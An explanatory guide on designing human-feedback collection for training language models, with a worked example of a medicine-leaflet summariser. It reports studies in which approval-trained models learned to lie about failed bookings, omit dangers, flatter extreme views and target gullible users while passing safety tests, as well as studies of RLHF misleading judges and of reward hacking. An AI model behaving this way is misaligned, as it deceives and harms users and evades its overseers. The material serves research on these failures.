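The researcher John Schulman inspired Lambert's question about letting the prompt writer judge the responses. The writer knows what they wanted, and may be the only one who can tell whether a response suits them. But a response can win their approval by repeating an opinion they expressed in the prompt. Another reviewer has less reason to reward that, though they may share the opinion.

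The writer could judge whether the reply met their needs, while someone with access to the source could check the facts. This is most practical for the last reply in a conversation.

To find out whether a second judge is worth the trouble, a developer could take 500 comparisons in which only one reply agrees with the writer's stated opinion and have someone else judge them too. If the writers pick the reply that agrees with them 65% of the time and the second judges pick it 55% of the time, the writers are probably rewarding agreement. At a minute each, the second set of judgements would take just over eight hours, and more if the judges have to read long conversations first.

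### Models that learn to win approval

Flattery is one of several ways a model can win approval without earning it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models in four kinds of conversation. They used KTO in repeated rounds, each time training the model on feedback about its latest responses.

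| Conversation | What tended to earn approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the user |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | Leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

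The model started safe in almost all of these conversations and learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds. The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In the emotional-support conversations, the researchers also tested what happens when only a few users reward harmful replies. They gave these users backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and described the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The model learned to do this even when it wasn't told that these users were gullible.

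Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling. If a model harms 2% of users, a developer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no harm (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the developer has to read 149 conversations. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the behaviour either, because the model scored about the same after training with 2% susceptible users as it had before.

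Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they added ordinary safety data to each round. This did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the emotional-support conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data. But it did improve the model's scores on the safety tests, which could make a developer think the problem was solved. Second, they had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead steered users away from booking. A developer therefore has to read conversations like those used in training, especially from groups that give unusually high approval. This takes reviewer time and may require access to sensitive chats.

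No real users took part in the experiment, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble. They concede that the setup for advice on risky choices was unrealistic. The 2% result matters because it could apply even if only a small minority of real users reward harmful replies, but the experiment can't show how many do.

Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators to be less exposed, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its response. Annotators who chat with the model, as Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers did, are an exception, because their messages contain clues about them.

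Evidence from human reviewers is disputed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people judged a model's answers to questions about stories. Their error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2% after RLHF with a general reward model, and from 42.9% to 58.5% after RLHF with a reward model trained for the task. When people judged computer programs, the error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

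Micah Carroll, who co-led the study of simulated users, and two other researchers examined the code behind these results. In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training setup cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the story, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They reran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human judgements.

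The original results are therefore weak evidence about well-designed RLHF. But a reviewer who judges the leaflet summary without seeing the leaflet is in the same position as that reward model. Showing reviewers the source avoids this problem, though they need time to read it.

### Longer conversations and persuasion

A model that talks to its judge has more opportunity to persuade them. The best measurements come from research on political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared a conversation with a 200-word message on the same issue. The conversation changed people's opinions 41% more with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5. But conversations averaged seven turns and probably contained far more text than the message, so some of the difference could come from the amount of information rather than the exchange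 itself.

A later experiment from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford helps to separate the two. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people, including champion debaters, argue for policies in text chats. The models changed opinions more than any group of people did. In one condition, the researchers made the models write short messages at human speed.

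| | Unrestricted AI | Restricted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 294 | 55 |
| Delay before each reply | Under 1 second | 92 seconds |
| Turns per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Factual claims per conversation | About 37 | About 12 |

The restricted models shifted opinions by 4.2 percentage points less, which put them level with debaters who had extra coaching. The number of turns was almost the same, so the models' advantage seems to come from how much they wrote and how quickly. This doesn't show that extra turns are harmless, because nobody assigned people to shorter or longer conversations.

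People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points when Hackenburg and colleagues asked again five to ten months later. A reviewer who gives a verdict at the end of a chat does so while the effect is still strong.

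These people reported their political opinions rather than judging response quality, and the models had instructions to persuade them. A model that summarises leaflets has no such instructions, but training it on approval could have a similar effect. The closest evidence on judging comes from the COVID-19 experiment, in which people with mainstream views became less accurate after hearing one model argue for a single answer.

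Chatbot researchers don't yet know whether longer conversations make this worse. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps of conversation, but the training was too unstable for them to learn much from it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied groups of conversations that could distort users' beliefs, and found that in most groups the conversations got worse as they went on. They had selected these conversations because they were risky, though, so long chats in general may not follow the same pattern.

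Researchers could randomly assign reviewers to judge the same leaflet summary, with a dose missing, after one, five or ten turns with the model that wrote it. If fewer noticed the omission after ten turns, the longer conversation would be affecting their judgement. Until someone runs that test, a developer can have people who weren't in the chat judge a sample of the final responses. If these people find many more faults than the original reviewers did, the original reviewers may have been persuaded by the model or just grown tired.

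### Who gives feedback, and what silence means

Most users neither rate a response nor complain about it, and the users who do either may be unusual. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and 800 are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied users press thumbs up and 10% of the others press thumbs down, the developer gets 16 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down. Only 44% of the ratings are positive, although 80% of users are satisfied. If a friendlier model then leads 4% of satisfied users to press thumbs up, the share of positive ratings rises to 62% without anyone being more satisfied.

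The share of risky conversations in Claude's feedback data appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma, McCain and colleagues can't tell whether the conversations changed, users came to trust the model more, or different people started giving feedback.

Silence is no easier to interpret when feedback is in words, since satisfied users and those who have given up both leave without replying. Judging by the figures from the *MonitrLLM* pilot, about a fifth of the failures participants reported were in conversations where a search of follow-ups would have found nothing. People also stay silent because of some barriers described earlier that are unrelated to the response, such as not knowing that a feedback button exists.

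A developer can check for this bias by asking a random sample of users for a rating and comparing the answers with the ratings that people volunteer. With 400 answers, the margin of error is about five percentage points. If only one user in ten responds, the developer has to interrupt 4,000 people to get that many, and those who respond may still differ from the rest.

Weighting can correct for differences that the developer can see. Software development accounts for about 40% of the Claude conversations that Sharma, McCain and colleagues sampled. If it accounted for only 10% of the ratings, each of those ratings should count four times. But weighting can't correct for differences in mood or patience that the logs don't record. If developers pay reviewers to judge every response, they don't have to guess what a missing rating means, but paid reviewers may want different things from ordinary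 users.

Some people also submit false feedback to make a model behave badly, so a developer should limit the influence of any one account.

### Length, formatting and confidence

Reviewers short of time may judge a response by how it looks. Arena's style adjustment suggests that length sways voters far more than headings or lists do. Lambert adds that the opening of a response can influence people's preferences too much. He considers length and formatting easier to detect and correct than sycophancy.

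The effect of length doesn't appear in every dataset. Bansal and colleagues found no clear difference in average length between the responses people preferred and those they rejected. But they capped responses at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so people had little extra length to reward.

A developer can first check how often reviewers prefer the longer response. A high rate doesn't prove that they are biased toward length, because the longer responses may be better. To test for bias, the developer can pad some responses without adding information and see whether reviewers prefer the padded versions. Two hundred such comparisons would take a little over three hours to review, plus the time to write the padding and check that it adds no information.

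Written feedback can push length in the other direction, as praise for concise responses did in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

There is less direct evidence on confident tone. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that in conversations that could distort users' beliefs, the most common cause was sycophantic agreement, followed by unjustified precision about things nobody could know. But Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that emphatic wording did not explain why AI models were more persuasive than people. The models used fewer emphatic words than people did, although they also hedged less.

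Neither study tested whether a confident response gets a higher rating than a hesitant one with the same content. A developer could test this by showing some reviewers a response with its hedges and others the same response without them, using both correct and incorrect answers. If removing "probably" raises the ratings of incorrect answers, reviewers are rewarding unwarranted confidence. To counter this, the developer could have reviewers check the main claims before rating, but this slows down every judgement.

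### Faults that are easy to name

Reviewers who give written feedback can report only the faults they can put into words. It is easy to write "You left out the maximum dose" but harder to describe a faintly condescending tone. A count of written complaints may therefore overstate how common omissions are relative to problems of tone.

OpenAI's testers may have run into this difficulty before the GPT-4o update. Some were concerned about changes in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly identified sycophancy during hands-on testing. In Scheurer and colleagues' study, most of the written feedback concerned coverage. That may be because the summaries often left things out, or because omissions are easy to describe.

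Planted faults can help distinguish rare faults from those reviewers rarely report. Suppose a developer gives reviewers equal numbers of summaries with a missing dose and with a condescending tone, and the reviewers report 80% of the missing doses but only 20% of the tone problems. In later feedback, 100 complaints about missing doses would suggest about 125 actual cases, and 20 complaints about tone would suggest about 100. Testing 100 planted faults at three minutes each takes five hours. The correction is only rough, because real faults may be harder to spot than planted ones.

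Another remedy is to ask for an overall rating beside the text box and let reviewers tick "something is wrong, but I can't say what". An interviewer can then follow up on responses that get a low rating but no explanation. This takes several minutes per response, and the interviewer has to avoid suggesting a fault that the reviewer hadn't noticed.

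## Planning a collection that uses both

Reviewers can describe faults in a critique that a score wouldn't show, but they can also use a score to record a dislike they can't explain. A team with a fixed amount of reviewing time therefore has to decide how much of each to collect. Suppose a team is building a model that summarises medicine leaflets and has 200 hours of reviewers' time. Reviewers need the leaflet in front of them, so the team allows 4 minutes to compare two summaries and 12 minutes to write a critique of one, which is about the same ratio that Scheurer and colleagues measured for summaries of Reddit posts. In 200 hours, the reviewers could make 3,000 comparisons or write 1,000 critiques.

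The team sets aside 20 hours to find out which qualities matter, 20 for a pilot and 40 for a final test. That leaves 120 hours for the main collection.

### 1. State the decision

Before it designs a feedback screen, the team should write down whether it wants to choose between two models, train a reward model, find faults that nobody has thought of, or adapt the summaries to one person. If it is choosing between models, it should also write down what result would change its mind. For example, a new model that costs twice as much to run might be worth adopting only if reviewers prefer its summaries at least 55% of the time.

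The decision also determines which summaries reviewers should see. To rank models for everyday use, the team should sample leaflets in proportion to how often patients ask about them. To find faults, it should include more difficult leaflets, such as those with separate doses for children. For a reward model, Lambert recommends collecting comparisons on responses from the current family of models, because different models write differently.

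### 2. Find out which qualities matter

Reviewers can write 100 critiques in twenty hours. The team should spread these over several models and many areas of medicine, and could replace some with interviews to draw out concerns that reviewers don't think to write down.

Yuan, Cho and Weston (2024), in *System-Level Natural Language Feedback*, show how to turn individual complaints into general rules. They used complaints that crowdworkers wrote about search-based chatbots for FITS, the dataset built by Xu and colleagues. Software grouped complaints with similar meanings into ten clusters, which the researchers read and merged into eight kinds. Users restated what they wanted in 27% of the complaints about replies and pointed the bot to its search results in 31%. The researchers concluded that a good reply should rely on the search results, stay concise and relevant, and sound confident.

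GPT-3.5 then rewrote 1,000 unsatisfactory replies according to these rules. The researchers trained a small version of BlenderBot 2 on the rewrites that a classifier approved, along with 1,000 replies that users had liked. In some versions, the researchers also gave GPT-3.5 a complaint about the particular reply it was rewriting.

| Training data | Replies classed as satisfactory |
|---|---|
| No added replies | 40.9% |
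| Liked replies | 41.7% |
| Liked replies and rewrites based on the rules | 55.7% |
| The same, with a human complaint for each rewrite | 61.2% |
| The same, with a GPT-3.5 complaint for each rewrite | 54.7% |

The rules accounted for most of the gain, and they can improve replies that nobody has complained about. But the classifier that scored the final replies also seems to have chosen the rewrites for training, so the bot may partly have learned to write replies that the classifier scores highly. The bot was also a small, dated model.

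The rule about confidence shows why an expert should review the results. Users disliked replies that began with "I'm not sure", so the researchers told GPT-3.5 to avoid such openings. In a leaflet summary, the same instruction could hide real uncertainty. The number of complaints also doesn't measure how serious a fault is. A missing maximum dose belongs at the top of the list even if only two of the 100 critiques mention it.

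### 3. Write a scoring guide

The guide should make clear which quality matters more when two conflict. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a guide used by more than 6,400 annotators for a successor to the HelpSteer2 data. Annotators rated each response on five qualities, ticked boxes for faults such as missing key information, and explained their overall rating in 50 to 250 words. They then chose the better response, marked how much better it was, and gave a reason in 10 to 50 words.

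Annotators gave the most weight to overall helpfulness, then to correctness and completeness, then to clarity. They could use length and complexity only to break ties. They also had to consider the effect of mistakes instead of counting them. In one of the guide's examples, a response that gives the right winner of a football tournament but the wrong date and city beats one that gets only the winner wrong, because the user had asked for the winner.

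The leaflet team can write a shorter guide. Reviewers first mark yes or no for whether each summary states the maximum daily dose, lists who must not take the medicine, and agrees with the leaflet. They then choose the summary they would rather give a patient. A summary that fails any safety check ranks below one that passes them all, even if it is better written.

The team could also use the guide itself as a reward during training, which is known as a rubric-based reward. An LLM judge checks each criterion, and the reward is the share of the available points that the response earns:

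reward = points for the criteria met / points for all criteria

Poorly chosen points can make training favour a dangerous summary. Suppose the maximum dose is worth 3 points, and plain wording, brevity, tone and layout are worth 1 each. A summary that meets every criterion except the dose gets 4/7, or 0.57, while one that meets only the dose criterion gets 3/7, or 0.43. The team can prevent this by giving no reward to a summary without the dose. The team also has to check the LLM judge's answers against those of human reviewers, because the model will learn to exploit any criterion that the judge checks badly.

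In a related method, Wang and colleagues put their guidelines in a model's prompt and trained the model to write a critique and then predict the annotators' ratings and preferences. The best version picked the better response 84.2% of the time on RM-Bench, a test for reward models, compared with 82.4% for their best ordinary reward model. But it started from a different language model, which may explain some of the difference, and it needed more than 100 times as much computing for each judgement.

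### 4. Pilot the guide

Three reviewers now judge the same 100 pairs, which takes 20 hours. The team measures their agreement, corrects it for chance and reads the pairs on which the reviewers disagreed. If two reviewers disagree because one accepts "take no more than eight tablets" as a maximum daily dose and the other wants it in milligrams, the guide needs another sentence to settle the question.

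Low agreement can have other causes. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, by Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, lists several from survey research, including tiredness and the habit of giving the same answer to every question. The team should show the pairs in a different order to each reviewer, so that the same pairs don't always come last. It can also repeat ten pairs later in the session. Reviewers who contradict themselves on the repeated pairs may be tired or guessing. If they are consistent but disagree with one another, they probably read the guide differently or want different things.

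Team members should judge some of the pairs too. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a study in which paid workers agreed with the researchers on only 46% of items in a summarisation task. But the researchers agreed with each other on only 60% of a small sample, so the low agreement was not due to the workers alone.

With 100 pairs, an agreement rate of 70% has a standard error of 4.6 points, so a rise to 75% after a revision could easily be due to chance. The team should also calculate agreement before removing difficult pairs. The HelpSteer3 preference data has a weighted kappa of 0.89, but Wang and colleagues measured it after removing disagreements.

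A pilot can also compare feedback formats. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) is a tool for such experiments with software agents, for example in a simple grid game. Users can rate or rank the agent's attempts, correct a move, demonstrate a better one or highlight what matters on the screen. The tool stores all this feedback in one data format, so researchers can compare the types or train a reward model on several at once.

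Metz and colleagues suggest measuring how reliable each type of feedback is by using items with known answers. For a choice between A and B, a common model is

P(choosing A) = σ(β × (quality of A − quality of B))

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model and a higher β means more reliable feedback. Suppose the leaflet team removes a warning from one summary in each of 50 pairs. If reviewers choose the intact summary 90% of the time when they see the two side by side, but rate it higher only 75% of the time when they see them separately, β is twice as high for side-by-side comparison (ln 9 against ln 3). The RLHF-Blender paper reports no user study, so it offers a way to compare formats but no evidence about which is best.

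### 5. Collect at scale

The standard error of a win rate, which shows how much it is likely to vary by chance, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the win rate and n is the number of independent comparisons. For 400 comparisons and a win rate near 50%, it is √(0.25 / 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 points. These comparisons take about 27 hours. A measured win rate of 55% would be two standard errors above 50%, which is just enough for the usual test of statistical significance.

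The next table shows what the team can get from the remaining 120 hours. The third column gives the chance of a significant result if reviewers really prefer the new model 53% of the time. The last column concerns a fault that occurs in 1% of summaries and reviewers notice half the time, so each critique has a 0.5% chance of revealing it. The number of critiques includes the 100 from step 2.

| Hours on comparisons and critiques | Comparisons (standard error) | Chance of detecting a 53% preference | Critiques | Chance of finding the rare fault |
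|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 0 | 1,800 (1.2 points) | 72% | 100 | 39% |
| 90 and 30 | 1,350 (1.4 points) | 60% | 250 | 71% |
| 60 and 60 | 900 (1.7 points) | 44% | 400 | 87% |
| 30 and 90 | 450 (2.4 points) | 25% | 550 | 94% |
| 0 and 120 | 0 | 0% | 700 | 97% |

A team choosing between two similar models should spend all 120 hours on comparisons, because every comparison contributes to the same estimate of which model is better. If the team is looking for unknown faults instead, it should spend all the hours on critiques, since each one may reveal a new fault.

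When one model is clearly better, the team needs far fewer comparisons. About 200 give an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 60%, and they take 13 hours. The rest of the time could go to critiques. The team should set the number of comparisons in advance, because stopping as soon as one model leads makes it easier to mistake a chance lead for a real difference.

These figures also assume that the comparisons are independent. If three people judge each of 600 pairs, their 1,800 answers contain less information than answers about 1,800 different pairs. With a correlation of 0.4 between reviewers, the 1,800 answers are equivalent to about 1,000 independent comparisons, and the standard error rises from 1.2 to 1.6 points. After the pilot, the team should usually get one judgement per pair and cover more leaflets.

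The team's 1,800 comparisons are few for a reward model, so it could first train on public data such as the HelpSteer3 preferences (40,476 pairs) and then continue with its own. It would still need its own comparisons, because Wang and colleagues had annotators skip requests for medical advice.

Collecting in batches gives the team time to correct mistakes. Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000 for weekly deliveries of preference data over six weeks. The buyer uses the early weeks to refine the instructions, expects to discard more of the data from those weeks, and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. The leaflet team could collect 300 comparisons a week for six weeks and retrain its reward model after each batch. Its training code needs to be ready before the first batch arrives. Otherwise, by the time the team can use the comparisons, the summaries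 in them may come from an outdated model.

#### Asking for reasons

If writing a short reason adds a minute to each comparison, 120 hours yield 1,440 comparisons instead of 1,800. Asking for a reason on every fifth comparison yields about 1,710 comparisons and more than 300 reasons.

The reasons in the HelpSteer3 data show what annotators paid attention to. Wang and colleagues searched them for keywords and found words about correctness in 49%, clarity or structure in 50%, and length or detail in 31%. For code, 38% mentioned length or detail, probably because the code guide asked annotators to check whether programs had enough explanatory comments. Reasons therefore partly reflect the instructions, and they also depend on how much people write. In the HelpSteer2 data, where reasons were more than twice as long, 68% contained words about correctness.

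The researchers trained their reward models on the reviewers' preferences, not on the reasons reviewers gave for them. The models beat the best published results on two tests by about ten points, but these results don't measure the value of the reasons. If a team has no training method that uses text, it should collect reasons to check whether reviewers follow the guide.

Longer critiques can be used directly for training. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used human feedback and edits to train one model to criticise a response and another to revise it. Producing more drafts, critiques and revisions raised the system's score on Arena Hard. For the leaflet team, such a system could catch a missing dose before the patient sees the summary, but each summary would take more computing.

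### 6. Test with another format

A model trained on comparisons may learn to win them without getting better at the task. Wang and colleagues found this kind of weakness in a reward model they trained on English data. When a correct and an incorrect response were both short, the model ranked the correct one higher 84.6% of the time. When the incorrect response was longer, the rate fell to 59.8%. For a model trained on their multilingual data, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The two models would have looked equally good in a test that used only short responses.

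Poor results can also mean that the test measures something different from what the annotators judged. When the same researchers trained a reward model only on code comparisons, it picked the correct program in 54.8% of cases on one benchmark, barely better than guessing. They suspect this was because their annotators also considered style and comments, while the benchmark counted only whether the program worked. The team has to decide whether its users need only working code or also good style and comments.

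The team can use the yes-or-no safety questions as its final test of the leaflet summaries. At 4 minutes per summary, reviewers can check 600 summaries in 40 hours, 300 from the old model and 300 from the new one. If 80% of the old model's summaries and 90% of the new model's state the maximum dose, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9. If the new model wins 60% of comparisons but its summaries state the maximum dose less often, the team shouldn't release it. The reviewers shouldn't have given any of the training feedback, and they shouldn't know which model wrote each summary. If the team trained the new model with a rubric-based reward that used the same questions, it needs a different test, such as asking people to work out a safe dose from the summary alone.

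The team has to test the trained model, not just the revised summaries it learned from. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the classifier approved 79.5% of the rewrites based on GPT-3.5's complaints and 74.6% of those based on human complaints. But the bot trained with human complaints did better, probably because people had pointed to specific search results more often.

### Matching the format to the purpose

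Adapting a model to individual people requires dividing the hours differently, because no one person will give 200 hours of feedback. The team could instead spend an hour with each of 200 people, using 20 minutes for an interview and 40 minutes for ten comparisons. It would use seven of each person's comparisons to adjust the model and the other three to test it. Three are too few to judge the result for any one person, but the 600 test comparisons across all 200 people are enough to show whether the method works on average.

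| Purpose | Recommended format | Main risk | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank two models | A few critiques, then one comparison for each of many pairs | Both models share a fault that comparisons can't reveal | Count how often each model's summaries include the required facts |
| Train a reward model | Comparisons of the current model's responses, with reasons for a sample | The reward model learns to favour length or style | Test it on pairs in which the worse response is longer |
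| Find unknown faults | Critiques and some interviews, with extra difficult cases | Reviewers miss faults or report only those that are easy to describe | Plant known faults and count how many they report |
| Adapt to one person | A short interview, then comparisons | The interviewer suggests preferences that the person didn't have | Predict the person's choices on new items, and repeat the test a month later |
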